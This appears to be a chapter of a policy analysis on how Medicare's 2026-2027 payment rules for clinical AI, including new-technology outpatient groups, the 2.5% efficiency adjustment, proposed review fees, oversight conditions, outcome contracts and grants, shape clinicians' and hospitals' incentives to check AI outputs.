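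Medicare pays hospital outpatient departments through a separate system that groups services by price. In July 2026, CMS proposed to label 36 clinical AI codes "Software as a Medical Service" and move 21 of them into groups for new technology while it worked out a permanent payment method. The 21 include retinal screening and software that predicts fractures from a CT scan, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026). The final rule, which CMS released in November, gives at least one software service its own payment from January 2027. Vektor Medical (2026) says hospitals will be able to bill for its heart-mapping software separately from the procedure it helps plan.

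Under the July proposal, hospitals would get the full price for each software service even when they bill several together, though CMS asked whether a different arrangement would be better. If one CT scan could support five analyses, the hospital would have a reason to order all five. Each could produce a finding that a clinician had to review, and none of the five payments would cover the time that review takes.

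The Health Tech Investment Act, a bill in Congress, would go further by placing qualifying AI services in the new-technology groups for at least five years, with the price based on costs reported by the manufacturer. Neither chamber's version had left committee by July 2026. The bill covers only AI that the FDA has cleared or approved as a medical device, so it excludes decision-support software that is exempt from device regulation because a clinician can review its recommendations. Neither the bill nor the exemption funds that review.

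| Route | Pays for software? | Pays for clinician work? |
|---|---|---|
| AMA's three classes | No | No |
| Autonomous retinal screening (92229) | Yes, as a practice expense | No |
| Temporary inpatient add-on | Yes | No |
| New-technology outpatient groups | Yes | No, doctors bill separately |
| Health Tech Investment Act (pending) | Yes, for FDA-authorised devices | No |
| Ordinary fee for reading a scan | Not separately | Yes, but nothing extra for checking AI |

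Under the terms in the last row, Medicare pays a radiologist the same fee whether she reads the scan carefully or glances at it and agrees with the AI. The fee therefore gives her no incentive to oversee the AI well.

Hospitals tend to receive no separate payment for the AI tools they use most. An ambient scribe, for example, has to cover its cost through saved time or extra visits, and careful checking reduces both. CMS has also proposed that, in 2027, a programme that adjusts clinicians' fees based on quality should give them credit for using AI, though credit for auditing AI would do more for oversight.

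### The efficiency adjustment

In 2026, Medicare made a 2.5% cut to the work RVUs of nearly all services that it does not pay for by time, and to the minutes it assumes a clinician spends performing each one. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Dive Into the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025), CMS got this figure from five years of productivity adjustments in an index of medical practice costs. CMS plans to repeat the calculation every three years, so the next cut is due in 2029.

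Medicare's reason, according to MGMA's *Work RVU Efficiency Adjustment* (2025), is that clinicians get faster as they gain experience and technology improves, so its assumptions about how long services take have probably become too generous. CMS also distrusts the surveys behind those assumptions, because few doctors answer them. In a statement quoted in Open Minds' *Final Medicare Physician Fee Schedule For 2026 Includes Policies To Address Undervaluation*, CMS pointed to long-standing criticism that Medicare overpays for some procedures and underpays for care that takes time, such as primary care. The argument is reasonable, since Medicare has no obvious reason to keep paying for ten minutes of work on a scan that now takes eight.

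CMS took the 2.5% cut from an economic index instead of timing the services, which is a problem for oversight. The cut is the same for a radiologist without AI, one whose AI saves her two minutes per scan, and one whose AI adds a minute spent checking false marks. CMS assumed that technology had saved time and made no allowance for the time needed to check it.

A single 2.5% cut takes only 15 seconds from a ten-minute service. If CMS made the same cut in 2026, 2029, 2032 and 2035, the total reduction would be 58 seconds, since 0.975⁴ is about 0.904. A radiologist could use that minute to compare the AI's marks with the scan. If the AI saved her more than a minute, the saving would still exceed the cut, so the adjustment threatens oversight mainly where checking takes up most of the time saved.

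The adjustment also affects some kinds of checking much more than others. Medical Economics lists interpreting diagnostic images among the services that CMS cut. Office and hospital visits are exempt, according to CAPC's *2026 physician fee schedule finalized*, so a doctor checking an AI-written visit note loses nothing.

Other changes in the fee schedule make a bigger difference to hospitals. Medicare paid most doctors about $32.35 for one work RVU in 2025. For the same amount of work on a service subject to the adjustment, it paid $32.57 in 2026 and will pay $31.81 in 2027. Payment will fall in 2027 mostly because a one-year increase funded by Congress ends, as KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* explains. In 2026, CMS also began to count only half of a doctor's work in a hospital when it allocates indirect costs such as rent and administration. The AMA calculates that this lowers payment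 for doctors' services in hospitals and similar facilities by 7% overall and raises it by 4% elsewhere.

CMS justifies the cuts on the grounds that doctors who work in hospitals have fewer office costs. But a hospital that employs its doctors bears the loss, and it could recover the money by asking them to read more scans per hour. The AMA warned in *What to expect from the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule* that the cuts could lower the quality of care. The AMA represents the doctors who would lose money, and nobody has yet measured whether the cuts lead doctors to check AI less carefully.

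### A fee for each documented review

Medicare could create a fee for checking AI outputs, which is currently unpaid. To bill for it, a clinician would record that she had reviewed an output, what she compared it with and what she decided. The fee would raise pay for careful reviewers. It would also lower c, the endocrinologist's cost of an override, if it covered her paperwork.

A fee per review would also pay doctors who sign without reviewing carefully. At $20 per review, a doctor who spends six minutes on each makes $200 an hour, while one who signs every 15 seconds makes $4,800. Their records could look the same, particularly if AI wrote them. Medicare could require a minimum time per review, but the computer can record only how long the output was open on the screen, not whether the doctor read it.

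A fee per alert would reward hospitals for using bad models as well as good ones. Suppose Medicare paid a hospital $20 for each sepsis alert that a nurse reviewed, and the hospital had one nurse on duty around the clock.

| | Less precise model | More precise model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 7% | 26% |
| Alerts per day | 95 | 26 |
| Fees per year | About $694,000 | About $190,000 |
| Cost of the post | $637,000 | $637,000 |
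| Result for the hospital | Gains about $57,000 | Loses about $447,000 |

Both models find the same number of patients with sepsis. The hospital would lose about half a million dollars a year by replacing the worse model with the better one.

Medicare has already had trouble with a similar payment. In remote patient monitoring, staff watch readings such as blood pressure from patients at home and step in when one is abnormal. Many practices hired outside companies to do this, so the practice sending the bill might have little to do with the care. TechTarget's *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years* reports that CMS blamed this arrangement for fraud and improper billing. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Center on Healthcare called the changes that followed a "cautionary tale" about paying for the volume of services instead of patients' outcomes.

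CMS would also have to lower other fees to offset a review fee, because by law changes to the fee schedule can't raise total Medicare spending by more than a small amount. A narrow fee might still be worth trying for second readings of scans where the first reader and the AI disagree. Hospitals could not easily create more of those cases, and an auditor could reread a sample.

### Payment that depends on oversight

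Medicare could instead pay for an AI service only if the hospital had an adequate system for overseeing it. The hospital might have to name the person responsible, test the tool on its own patients, staff the reviews, and follow up on a sample of both accepted and rejected outputs. The payment would not rise with the number of alerts, so the hospital would not earn more from a model that raised many false alarms.

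Under new rules that start in January 2029, Medicare will pay for remote monitoring only if the practice directly employs the staff who do it and they work under the billing clinician's general supervision, according to National Law Review's *CMS Finalizes Remote Monitoring Guardrails for 2027* (2026). Practices may still buy the devices and software from outside companies. CMS had proposed to start in 2027 but delayed the rule after practices and companies warned that some monitoring programmes would have to close.

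The rule shows that Medicare can attach staffing conditions to a technology payment, but also that such conditions are hard to write, since CMS has not yet defined "direct employee". A similar rule for hospital AI would suit Kaiser, whose remote nurses work for the same organisation as its ward nurses. It could exclude a rural hospital without its own radiologist that pays a remote one to review its scans, even if she does the job well. A better condition would require that a qualified person reviews the output and can reach someone at the bedside, whoever employs the reviewer.

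Hospitals might also meet the conditions only on paper. A committee that meets twice a year costs little, and an inspector can more easily confirm that it exists than that it does anything. It would help to require hospitals to report results, such as how many planted errors their reviewers caught or what happened to 50 patients whose alerts the reviewers dismissed. Hospitals could still coach staff for the planted-error test, but the staff would at least get practice at finding errors.

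These conditions have little force when Medicare has no separate payment to withhold. It could withhold an add-on payment for CT software, but a hospital usually has to fund a ward's sepsis model out of the payment for the admission. To enforce oversight of that model, Medicare would have to make it a condition of some larger payment, and a small failure in one tool could then cost the hospital far more than the harm it caused.

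### Paying for results

Payment for outcomes lets the organisation decide how much checking is worthwhile. Medicare is expanding this kind of payment. Halleman reports that a mandatory national model for joint replacements starts in 2028. Another mandatory model, for heart failure and low back pain, rewards specialists who spot early signs of a chronic condition worsening, according to ADvancing States' *2026 Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule*.

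Singh and colleagues use heart failure to explain how a payment contract changes a doctor's response to AI. In their example, the software recommends that a primary care doctor start a drug, and the doctor refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. Under fee-for-service, which pays for each service separately, the referral creates more billable visits and nobody loses money if treatment starts late. Under a contract that rewards quick improvement, the delay costs the organisation money, so it has a reason to train the doctor to start the drug safely.

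Fee-for-service can also encourage needless tests. If the endocrinologist earned $100 from a biopsy after costs, that would discourage her from overriding the AI's flag on the nodule as much as another half-hour of unpaid paperwork would. A half-hour of paperwork was enough to leave her with no financial reason ever to override.

Medicare's ACCESS model pays for results in technology-supported care of chronic conditions. Akin Gump notes that the FDA has announced a related pilot for digital health devices. Paying for results suits a condition like high blood pressure, where a reading a few months later shows whether treatment has worked. An organisation in the model could use AI to adjust medicines and spend its money on reviewing difficult cases. It could also earn more by enrolling patients who were likely to improve anyway, so Medicare has to adjust for how ill patients are when they enrol.

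Rare errors are a bigger problem. If an unchecked AI harms one patient in 2,000, an organisation with 1,000 patients will probably see no harm in a given year, and its bonus will be the same whether or not it checks. Small hospitals' results also vary too much to judge. A hospital with 50 sepsis patients a year and a 20% death rate expects 10 deaths, but chance alone often moves that figure by three in either direction. If good checking prevented 16% of the deaths, that would be fewer than two a year.

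A single payment for a whole course of care does not ensure that the patient gets all of it. Medicare pays surgeons one sum for an operation and the follow-up visits. CMS says several years of data show that these visits are not taking place, although it still pays for them. A hospital could likewise accept a bundled payment that covers time for checking AI output and not do the checking.

Outcome contracts weaken the temptation to turn saved time into more appointments, but don't remove it. Suppose a doctor checks her scribe's notes in 20 minutes a day instead of 40 and uses the saved time for one more $100 visit. Under fee-for-service, her practice gains $22,000 over 220 working days. If the practice belongs to an ACO that keeps 60% of its savings, each extra visit also adds $100 to the spending that Medicare compares with the benchmark, which costs the ACO $60. Together, the practice and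 the ACO still gain $40 per visit. The practice itself may gain more, because other members share the ACO's loss. A clinic with a long waiting list also has good reasons other than money to add the visit.

From 2027, Medicare will also pay more for complex visits, through an add-on of 16% of the visit's base value for most clinicians and 32% for those in ACOs. On a $100 visit, the higher rate would cover almost ten minutes of a doctor's time at $200 an hour. The new add-ons replace an existing flat payment, so not all of this money is new, and doctors don't have to spend it on checking AI. Commenters objected to paying two doctors differently for identical work. For oversight, one advantage of tying payment to the visit is that doctors can't increase it by generating more alerts.

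### Grants and shared posts

A hospital with few patients would gain little from a review fee or an outcome bonus. The fee would bring in too little to pay for a post, and the bonus would depend heavily on luck. A grant could pay for oversight directly.

The amount depends on what the grant pays for. If 21 small hospitals each had a dedicated nurse post, they would spend about $13.4 million a year in total. If they shared one remote post, as Kaiser's hospitals do, they would spend $637,000 in total, or about $30,000 each. For a hospital with 1,000 admissions a year, that is $30 per admission instead of $637. Each hospital would still need a nurse who could go to the patient, but with few alerts, that nurse could do this alongside other work. The hospitals would also need compatible record systems and an agreement on who is responsible if the remote nurse phones and nobody answers.

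A grant gives a hospital no financial reason to collect signatures, run noisy models or order extra tests. However, the hospital may use it to replace money it would have spent anyway, and the nurses may leave when it runs out. A one-off grant suits work that ends, such as testing a model on local patients or connecting the hospital to a remote centre. The nurses' wages need yearly funding. If a funder will pay only for the installation, the hospital would be wiser to turn down the grant, because it would get the alerts without anyone to answer them.
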